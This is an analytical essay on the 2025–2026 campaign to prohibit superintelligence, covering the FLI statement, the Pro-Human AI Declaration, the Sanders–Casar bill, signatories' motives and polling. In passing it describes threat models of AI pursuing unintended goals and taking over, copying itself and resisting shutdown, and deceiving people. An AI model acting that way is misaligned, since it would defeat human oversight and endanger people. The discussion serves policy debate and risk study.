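# Whether shared fears about superintelligence can unite a coalition that disagrees about human nature

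## What is being claimed, and what would count as an account of human nature?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody had built such a system, but several leading companies had said they meant to. FLI's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed, as did the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg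 Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

These people do not agree about what a person is. Bannon said in The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon* that something deeper than AI alone worried him. He said that robotics, gene editing and several other fields are converging with AI on "enhanced homo sapiens", and that parents will face "horrible decisions" about which kind of human to be. Hinton said in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that non-biological things can be "other beings like us", and that people resist the idea because "we really think we're special". The philosopher Shannon Vallor describes a similar dispute with Bengio in Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. He seemed to her to be reducing human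 intelligence to the optimisation of tasks, and she saw "with shock" that they were arguing about human beings rather than machines.

Some supporters of a prohibition hold that disagreements about human nature don't matter to the demand they share, because agreement on what to avoid is enough. Their critics reply that a real policy has to specify what it covers, who controls it and when it ends, and that people cannot settle those points without agreeing on values, and perhaps on what it means to be human.

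### The terms

"Superintelligence" has several meanings in the political debate. The preamble to the FLI statement, reprinted in the commentary *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, uses the word for AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar set a lower bar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matched people across many kinds of work would therefore fall under the bill but not the statement. Roll Call reported that Trump has started using the word for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

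A pause is a prohibition on developing superintelligence that lasts until stated conditions, called exit conditions, are met. The FLI statement's exit conditions are a broad scientific consensus that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) presented the demand as a pause. Hardin quotes Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. The two descriptions are compatible, since forbidding something until it is safe is much the same as requiring safety first.

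Some related demands are not pauses in this sense. FLI's open letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so its minimum was a length of time, not a state of knowledge. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge that online video creators promote, asks for a "global slowdown". Sanders and Casar combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with a separate halt to advanced AI. According to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the halt would last until a federal regulator has established safety rules. They also call this halt a "pause", which can cause confusion.

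A worldview is a religious, moral or philosophical outlook that covers most of life. The political philosopher John Rawls called it a comprehensive doctrine. An account of human nature is narrower, a view of what human beings are, what makes them valuable and what a good life is for them. Most worldviews contain one, but people with different worldviews can agree about human nature. For example, a Catholic and a secular Kantian may both hold that every person has a dignity that no one may trade away, and disagree about nearly everything else.

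### Three accounts of human nature

One account holds that human beings bear the image of God. The mathematician and Christian writer John Lennox told Bible Gateway that the "unique significance of human beings" in Genesis is hugely important for understanding civilisation. On this view, human worth comes from God rather than ability, so a machine that outperformed everyone at everything would not reduce it. The account also holds that a good life involves more than health and happiness, and Lennox warned that technology cannot give people meaning or deal with sin.

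A second account treats a human being as an evolved animal with interests. People matter because they feel, want and plan, and their lives go well when their interests are satisfied. Being human carries no special weight on this account, so another animal, or conceivably a machine, could matter in the same way. Hinton's remark about "beings like us" fits this account more easily than the first, though it does not commit him to it.

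Another view is that humans are self-transforming creatures with no fixed form. On this view, what is valuable about people is their capacity to choose and revise what they are, and a good life might include changing one's body or mind a great deal. This fits well with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Bannon, who opposes transhumanism, says in Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA* that a transhumanist is somebody who sees "Homo sapien here and Homo sapien-plus" on the far side of the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve itself and change becomes extremely fast.

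Transhumanism differs from successionism, the view that it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. A transhumanist may want humans to become something more and still be horrified at the thought of a machine killing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss successionist objections on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page there, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, cites Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), among researchers and executives who have said that the world might be better without humans.

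People who hold any of the three accounts can condemn an accident that kills everyone. They are likely to disagree about whether enhanced humans would be a loss, whether an AI with experiences would deserve anything, and whether humanity should stay in charge permanently.

Much of what people say against superintelligence does not amount to an account of human nature. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most people do not want a rogue AI to kill them, their families or their friends. This describes what people want, but does not explain why human lives are worth protecting. "Humans must stay in control" is a value judgement, and it becomes part of an account only when someone adds a reason based on what humans are. A theory of intelligence, such as the one Vallor heard from Bengio, explains at most what human beings are and does not directly imply anything about their worth.

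It matters how much a view must include to count as an account of human nature. If wanting humanity to survive were enough, every member of the coalition would share an account, and there would be little to argue about. If only a complete theology or philosophy counted, hardly any law in history could have needed one.

### Four levels of agreement

People who back the same demand can agree with each other at four levels:

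1. on an action, such as a prohibition;
2. on the danger that justifies the action;
3. on the values that make it a danger;
4. on the account of human nature beneath those values.

People can support the same action without agreeing on the danger it should prevent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call for a halt mainly because they fear that an AI could pursue goals its makers did not intend (misalignment) and take over. But they point out that a halt would also guard against mass unemployment, instability between states and the misuse of AI by malicious people, so others may support it without sharing their main fear. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreement on a result, but not on the theory behind it, an incompletely theorized agreement.

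People who agree about a danger do not necessarily agree about what to do. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not propose a law, and the three companies kept building more powerful systems. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told reporters that the two "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he did not endorse the ban and asked for a "more measured approach".

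The second level is easy to confuse with the third. Suppose two people both name loss of human control as the danger. One values self-government for its own sake, while the other cares about control only because an uncontrolled machine would probably kill people. Given convincing evidence that the machine would be benevolent, only the second person would stop objecting. Two people who both value self-government for its own sake may still differ at the fourth level. One may believe that God gave humans responsibility for the world, and the other that a self-transforming being has to make its own choices.

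The levels give an order of justification, but people don't have to work through them in that order before they sign anything. Agreement at a lower level also doesn't guarantee agreement at a higher one. Two Christians who share the same doctrine of the image of God can disagree about whether to sign a treaty with China.

### The two arguments

Yudkowsky and Soares give the sufficiency claim, that agreement on risks is enough to justify and sustain a pause, its plainest statement. In If Anyone Builds It's *Aligned to whom?*, they advise world leaders to separate the question of whether to rush ahead and build superintelligence from the question of what to do with it if someone could build it safely. They have an answer of their own to the latter: an AI that pursues what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wish to be. They call that whole discussion a distraction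 for the present. If Anyone Builds It's *Keep the Coalition Large* applies the same thinking to campaigning, where they ask allies not to tie other causes, such as opposition to AI art or to drone warfare, to this one. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Under present conditions, building superintelligence carries an unacceptable risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
2. People reject that outcome whatever their worldview, each for reasons of their own.
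3. A pause would prevent the outcome or make it much less likely.
4. People can adopt a pause and keep it in force without first agreeing on the values and accounts of human nature that divide them.
5. So agreement on the risks is enough to justify and sustain a pause.

The argument depends on premise 4. Many people reject premise 1, but they see no need for a pause, and the coalition's members disagree only after accepting that premise. The size of the risk does affect how plausible premise 4 looks. Yudkowsky and Soares write that rushing ahead "would get all of us killed", and few other considerations matter much against near-certain death. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. At 10%, a supporter has more reason to ask who would lose from a pause and what they would lose.

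The policy objection is that writing, enforcing and ending a pause needs deeper agreement on values:

1. A working pause must specify what it covers, who enforces it and by what means, and when it ends.
2. More than one set of answers would avert the catastrophe, and each distributes costs and powers differently.
3. To choose among them, people have to rank goods such as liberty, prosperity, national strength, the relief of disease and human control, and a shared fear does not supply the ranking.
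4. People who rank these goods differently will not settle on one set of answers, or will not stand by it, unless they first reach deeper agreement on values.
5. So a pause needs more than agreement on the risks.

Here too, premise 4 is the most open to challenge. Someone could accept the first three premises and reply that opponents regularly bargain and vote without converting one another. A stronger form of the objection adds that values rest on accounts of human nature, so agreement on values requires agreement on what human beings are. A critic of the coalition can hold the weaker form and reject the stronger.

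### Starting, defining, enforcing and ending a pause

"Sustain a pause" covers several tasks, and each side may be right about some of them. To start a pause, enough people and governments must decide that there should be one. The policy writer Dean Ball complained that any operational version of the FLI demand "would not feel nice to sign". According to *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

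A pause needs a definition that a court or an inspector can apply. The Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own description, models already in use have that capacity. Supporters who are equally afraid of extinction can still disagree about whether to give up those models.

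Enforcement requires someone with the power to inspect and punish. The bill provides for up to 20 years in prison. Scher and colleagues, at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. It would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any computing cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (specialised AI chips; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility, and some research would become illegal. They concede that the scheme gives up some benefits of AI, opens some paths to authoritarian abuse and gives up the American lead. Not everyone who shares their alarm would accept China as a partner. At a rally in Washington in September 2026, Sanders called for a treaty with China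 to pause advanced AI, while Bannon, speaking next, wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

To end a pause, someone must judge that the exit conditions hold or decide that they never can. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might last decades. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never exist. The "until proven safe" clause troubled him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised and supposed the drafters had meant the clause as a concession to people like Ball. Two signatories can want the same prohibition today but differ over whether they hope its conditions will ever be met.

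## Who has joined the call to stop superintelligence, and do they fear the same thing?

The coalition has signed two main texts, both organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The shorter and better known is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. The other is the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which lists the prohibition on superintelligence as one of 33 principles.

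### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand, a prohibition with two conditions for lifting it, takes 30 words. A short preamble gives the reasons. It opens with the concession that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", then lists people's concerns about the companies' plans: "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, risks to national security, and "even potential human extinction". The text doesn't rank these dangers or tie the prohibition to any one of them.

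The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023, was much narrower because extinction was the only danger from AI it named. Someone who found extinction far-fetched had no reason to sign it, but could sign the 2025 Statement out of concern for jobs or civil liberties. FLI's signatories had to agree on less, even though FLI asked governments for far more than the Center for AI Safety had.

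This helped bring in people from well outside computer science. Besides the politicians, pastors and scientists already mentioned, Hardin lists Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Tegmark told O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds." Tegmark also wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign.

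It is unclear how many people have signed since. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures at the end of October 2025. In mid-2026 the Statement's site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters showed 134,015. The signatures do not show which of the dangers in the preamble led each person to sign.

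### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI then gathered its allies to write a longer document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). It is headed "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026", but the fullest account of the meeting, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), places it in early January. About 90 people came to a Marriott hotel without knowing who else would be there. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union officials and organisers from the left of the Democratic Party. The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, and the list of attendees is still private.

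FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because companies tend to dominate such meetings through their size and money. FLI had invited people from the industry to its 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, which produced 23 principles for AI research that were more hopeful. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who now run or own leading AI companies, were among those who endorsed them.

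Some people from the industry have since moved towards the coalition. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has signed the Declaration. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their request falls well short of calling for a prohibition.

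The Declaration sorts its principles under five headings:

1. "Keeping Humans in Charge" contains the prohibition, almost word for word, along with off-switches and a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves.
2. "Avoiding Concentration of Power" opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts, and asks companies to share the gains broadly.
3. "Protecting the Human Experience" covers children, addiction and deception, and adds that AI should not supplant family, friendship and faith communities.
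4. "Human Agency and Liberty" rules out legal personhood for AI and protects privacy, speech and religious practice.
5. "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies" makes developers liable for harm and proposes criminal penalties for some executives.

Most of the 33 would apply to AI that people already use. A parent worried about chatbots or an actor worried about digital copies could support many of them without having a view about superintelligence.

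Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position in the Declaration, so only five or six of the roughly 90 people there did not. That is high for such a mixed group, but FLI had chosen the attendees, and the figure covers only positions that reached the final text. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition wrote the Declaration over several workshops before meeting in New Orleans to ratify it. Near-unanimity would be unsurprising if the drafters had already dropped the divisive ideas.

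Signing the Declaration also commits people to less than it may seem. Only the Future of Life Institute (FLI) signed the preamble, which condemns a "race to replace" humans. Everyone else agrees "with the spirit of" the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, attached a statement that FLI prints beneath the Declaration. It describes work as "an essential element of human dignity", a claim not found in the 33 principles. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Brendan Steinhauser signed too, and six months later he declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar bill. These positions are compatible, since someone can agree with the spirit of 33 principles and still disagree about a particular law.

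By 5 December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed the Declaration. The organisations listed in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) include the Arizona Green Party, Cornerstone Christian School, the Buddhism & AI Initiative and Humans First, a campaign group where Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, is a senior fellow.

### The reasons they give

Many signatories have publicly explained why they signed. Hardin reprints comments that Stuart Russell, Stephen Fry and Prince Harry wrote for the launch of the Statement. Hardin also quotes comments written for the Declaration's launch by Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, spoke to Nguyen. Allen sent written remarks to NBC News for *Pro-human AI declaration brings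 together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. The longest explanation is Benanti's essay in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*.

| Signatory | In their own words | Main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, AI scientist | By its developers' account, the technology has "a significant chance to cause human extinction" | Extinction |
| Stephen Fry, actor | "a power that we could neither understand nor control" | Loss of control |
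| Prince Harry | AI should "serve humanity, not replace it" | Replacement |
| Michael Toscano, family policy researcher | "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families" | Replacement, above all in the family |
| Anthony Aguirre, head of FLI | "extraordinary power within a handful of billionaires and their machines" | Concentrated power |
| Paolo Benanti, Franciscan and ethicist | To confuse data processing with wisdom is "a grave spiritual and ontological error" | Offence against God or dignity |
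| Joe Allen, campaigner | "a fundamentally anti-human technology" | Offence against dignity |
| Randi Weingarten, union leader | "we need humanity to be at the center of AI" | None in particular |

The sorting is rough, because most of these people fear more than one thing. Aguirre also mentions lost jobs and harm to children. Toscano speaks up for "the American worker" as well as the family. Benanti's essay touches on nearly everything in the table, as well as surveillance, lethal weapons and data centres' energy use. Short comments written for a press release are also a poor guide to how people rank their worries, so Russell may care about jobs too, and Prince Harry about extinction.

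Even so, their reasons differ. Russell's comment is about probability and safety engineering, and would make equal sense to a Catholic, an atheist or a transhumanist who wanted to stay alive. Toscano thinks that Silicon Valley and the federal government are already doing something wrong, and his complaint would stand even if the chance of extinction were zero. Benanti objects to a mistaken idea of intelligence. He writes that Christians see wisdom and moral reasoning as qualities of the soul, the "divine spark", which no computation has.

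Weingarten's reasons for joining are mostly strategic, and the coalition's breadth is one of them. Her union had its own "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools, which she found remarkably close to FLI's thinking. She told Nguyen that the Declaration was the mission statement of a "key demanding coalition", meaning an alliance of political opponents who press the government together. Lawmakers might ignore teachers who ask for child safety, but they would find it harder to ignore teachers, other unions and churches at once.

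A few signatories seem worried about something other than superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for example, asked why AI needs to "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies", and said that this is what the big companies mean when they talk about superintelligence. He was describing products that already exist. The prohibition he signed for would leave them in place, so it would not resolve any of his complaints.

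People can also sign the same document for different reasons, depending on who presents it. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page for the Declaration, opens with "Billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and goes on to energy bills, surveillance and the rich getting richer. Someone who signed there endorsed the same principles as someone who signed because of Toscano's remarks about the family, but after hearing quite different arguments.

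The signatories do share one positive idea, that AI should be a tool. Johnnie Moore wants "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wants "controllable AI tools to help real people today". Moore calls superintelligence dangerous and immoral, and both men call it "completely unnecessary". If they are right, a pause would sacrifice little and the reasons for it would hardly matter. But their claim is a forecast about how much weaker systems can advance medicine and science. A signatory who came to doubt it would have to weigh lost cures against whichever danger they had signed to prevent.

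### Which fears would a safe superintelligence remove?

If developers built a superintelligence that reliably did what its operators told it to and never harmed anyone by accident, some of the coalition's members would have what they asked for, but others would have more to fear than before.

The fear of extinction would shrink the most, since an obedient system would not be misaligned. But such a system might still help a person who wanted to kill millions. Hardin quotes Bengio as asking for systems that are incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Obedience deals only with misalignment, so a system that satisfied Bengio would have to refuse some orders.

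Loss of control can mean that nobody is able to stop the machine, or that people give control away. If Fry worries about the first, a machine that obeyed its operators would resolve his worry, though the public might still have no control over it. Benanti calls "morally unacceptable" both building uncontrollable systems and "over-delegating our critical decisions to them". A superintelligence that gave excellent advice and always obeyed would make over-delegation more tempting. Judges, generals and ministers could keep the formal power to overrule it but hardly ever use that power.

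Replacement would probably get worse if superintelligence were obedient, because employers have more reason to replace staff with a machine that follows instructions than with one that might rebel. Tegmark told AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job", and his argument applies even if the machine is safe. AI companions could likewise displace friends and spouses because they were patient and harmless. People could order an obedient system to leave certain jobs and relationships alone, but whether anyone did would depend on who controlled it.

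That is why making superintelligence obedient worsens the fear of concentrated power more than any other. A machine that outperforms everyone at strategy, science and persuasion, and does whatever its owner says, would give its owner more power than any ruler has had. Aguirre's handful of billionaires would be better off with it than with a superintelligence they could not control, which would threaten them too.

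The objection that superintelligence offends God or human dignity is harder to place. If the wrong lies in treating a computation as wise, or in making people feel redundant, making the machine safe would not lessen it, which suggests a permanent ban. Benanti's essay nevertheless says that superintelligence must not proceed without a "broad, verified scientific consensus" on safety and control and "clear public consent", the same conditions the Statement sets for lifting its ban. At least on paper, then, his theology lets him accept a test that could one day be met. Allen is probably less flexible. He told NBC News that the signers ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "a few of us quasi-Luddites", and he considers the technology anti-human, so it is difficult to see what evidence of safety would reconcile him to it.

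The first exit condition, safety and controllability, therefore addresses the fears of Russell and Fry much better than those of Toscano or Aguirre. People who fear unemployment, oligarchy or the decline of the family can rely only on the second condition, public buy-in.

### What the public says

FLI has commissioned two surveys relevant to the prohibition. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to how this report uses "superintelligence". They also read that many researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks.

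The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents opposed building superhuman AI, either at all or until there is proof that people can keep it safe and under control. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the two positions separately, with 30% choosing "never" and 34% choosing development only after safety and control are confirmed. Nearly half of the 64% therefore opposed building it even with such proof.

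The policy questions have a similar problem. In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. At least 37% must have supported both, although a government cannot do both at once. Many respondents probably wanted caution in general and had no settled view about which policy would achieve it.

The survey also asked about reasons. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists six risks of superhuman AI and the share of people who called each one a good reason not to develop it:

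| Risk | Good reason not to develop |
|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

The near-identical figures may mean that people who dislike the technology accept whatever reason the pollster offers them, rather than that the public shares all the coalition's fears equally. When a YouGov poll from March 2025, which FLI cites, asked about concern instead, 74% were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies, and only 37% that it could end the human race.

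Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more afraid of it. Among people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% counted extinction as a good reason to hold back, compared with 48% of those who scored low. This is partly because the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and anyone who believes those things is likely to be more worried.

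Some of the coalition's leaders object to remaking human beings, but the public that backs their prohibition does not, on the whole, share this objection. In the same sample, 58% said that ending disease, ageing and death would be a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 53% said the same of expanding human capabilities and consciousness. Toscano and Bannon would regard these transhumanist goals as reasons to stop.

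In the Future of Life Institute's later survey, conducted online on 19 and 20 February 2026, 1,004 likely voters were asked which they preferred in pairs of opposing statements. The margin of error was 4.7 points. In the main pair, the first statement described AI that serves people, with humans in charge, children protected, strong privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and accountable companies. The second described fast progress with few heavy rules, in which safety comes mainly from engineering and "markets decide what works". According to the institute, 80% chose the first and 10% the second. Support for the first was 89% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% among Trump voters.

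The two statements were unbalanced because the first combined several concerns. A voter who cared only about children, or only about privacy, had to choose it, and the survey counted them as supporting the whole package. The result shows that hardly anyone in either party wants AI companies left to themselves, but the 80% may still disagree about what is wrong.

In the same survey, 69% agreed that development of superintelligence should be prohibited "until there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, "with strong public support", while 9% disagreed and about a fifth did neither. This is the best evidence that the Statement's demand is popular. But the question combined the demand with the conditions for lifting the prohibition, and it mentioned no drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or an advantage for China.

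AP-NORC, a pollster with no stake in the campaign, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) on 8 October. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report its finding that 64% of American adults think AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Roughly half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

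These questions were about AI in general, so the answers cannot confirm the support for a prohibition that FLI found. They do confirm that concern about AI crosses party lines, and that ordinary people worry about their jobs as much as about human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that job losses, including his own, were his main concern. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night, which would not require superintelligence.

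### Do disagreements about AI risk come from values?

A coalition across worldviews would be surprising if people's views about AI risk came mainly from their values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether they do, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series that often covers technology. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions that guests had reached about AI's risks and effects, along with the chain of premises behind each one. The models sorted the premises into five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and evaluations (judgements about what is desirable). Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and decided the result. Human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and had no reservations about 196.

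The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and identified where the arguments disagreed. They set aside any disagreement that would disappear if another were resolved, and called the rest root disagreements. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, and only 11% about evaluations. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

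Disagreements about jobs followed a similar pattern, with nearly half rooted in forecasts and 7% in evaluations. In arguments about AI and human relationships, by contrast, evaluations made up a third of the disagreements, and guests also argued about definitions. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepted the measurements and questioned whether comfort from a machine was the good that people were looking for. This debate had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions in total, and the excess of value disagreements was not statistically significant.

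The findings favour the sufficiency claim in one respect. If people on opposite sides already agree that extinction would be terrible, then evidence about what AI will do could persuade an optimist to support a pause without changing the optimist's values. The study is less helpful to the coalition's wider programme, because the Declaration's principles on family, friendship and faith are part of the debate in which guests disagreed about what is good.

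But Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, and most of the coalition's members are already pessimistic. The study's comparison of Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio is closer to the coalition's situation. The two agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but disagreed partly about causes and also about values, including whether the government should act when a change benefits people on average but hurts some of them.

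## Why might agreement on what to avoid be enough for a pause?

Optimists and pessimists about AI mostly agree that human extinction would be terrible, and Yudkowsky and Soares want that agreement alone to be the basis for a worldwide ban. On the If Anyone Builds It page about the question "Aligned to whom?", they accept that people differ enormously about right and wrong, religion and policy, and that anyone who gave a superintelligence "human values" would have to decide whose. They reply that nobody can yet get any particular goal into an AI, so for now there is no such decision to make.

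They go further and call the question of what to do with a safe superintelligence "a trap". Superintelligence, they write, is "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". Leaders who discuss how to use a safe superintelligence start to think of it as a prize for whoever builds it first. Each company or government then has a reason to hurry and to fear that its rivals are hurrying. Hurrying makes it more likely that somebody builds the machine before anyone can control it, in which case the winner gains nothing.

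This is a good argument against treating superintelligence as a prize, but a weaker one against discussing its use at all. A government may want to build superintelligence first mainly because it fears living under one that its rival owns, and a credible promise to share the benefits could reduce that fear. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this. They advise leaders who must raise the subject to avoid winner-takes-all proposals, and their own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the AI serve the considered wishes of all living humans.

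In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise campaigners to set one test for allies: "Should humanity go extinct, and be replaced by something bleak?" Anyone who answers no can join, whatever they think about self-driving cars or AI in schools. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the coalition to fall apart if members must first agree on a long list of other matters. They point to the Cold War, when East and West cooperated to prevent nuclear war while each still saw the other as a threat.

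The Pro-Human AI Declaration does what Yudkowsky and Soares warn against by putting the prohibition beside 32 other principles. But a longer list also attracts supporters. Randi Weingarten's teachers' union, for example, might have ignored a text about extinction alone. Yudkowsky and Soares's advice fits a law or a treaty better than a declaration, because governments have to accept a treaty as it stands, while the Declaration's signatories only had to agree with its spirit.

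Yudkowsky and Soares's test also requires less agreement than it appears to. A successionist could answer no too, because successionists hope for a replacement that is not bleak. Yudkowsky and Soares can set aside their dispute with successionists only because they are confident that an AI nobody controls would produce something bleak.

### A version for governments

Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, makes the same argument to states in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He starts from sovereignty, which democracies, monarchies and one-party states all want to keep. He argues that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could escape a government's command because it could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. It would therefore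 threaten the sovereignty of every state, including the one that built it. Because no state has an interest in that, Browne concludes that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil first and then gather a coalition of states.

Browne compares the development of superintelligence with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. By contrast, he says, leading scientists report that no technical means of controlling superintelligence is in sight.

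Browne's argument needs no theory of human nature, but a government can accept all of it and still keep building superintelligence. Almost by definition, no state gains from a technology that no one can control. But a government that expects to control its own superintelligence will think Browne is talking about somebody else's. It disagrees with him about how likely loss of control is, and a shared attachment to sovereignty does not resolve that disagreement.

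### Starting from the worst evil

Judith Shklar, a political theorist and refugee from Nazism, argued in her 1989 essay "The Liberalism of Fear" that politics can start from a worst evil without agreement on a highest good. Hall (2023), in *Complacent and Conservative?*, explains how she distinguished her view from two other kinds of liberalism, both of which she thought too hopeful. In one, governments exist to protect rights that God or nature has laid down. In the other, which she associated with John Stuart Mill, freedom matters because it lets people develop their characters. Shklar began with "what is to be avoided", above all cruelty, by which she meant stronger people deliberately inflicting pain on weaker ones to achieve some end. Her basic norm was to prohibit cruelty, except where some cruelty was necessary to prevent worse.

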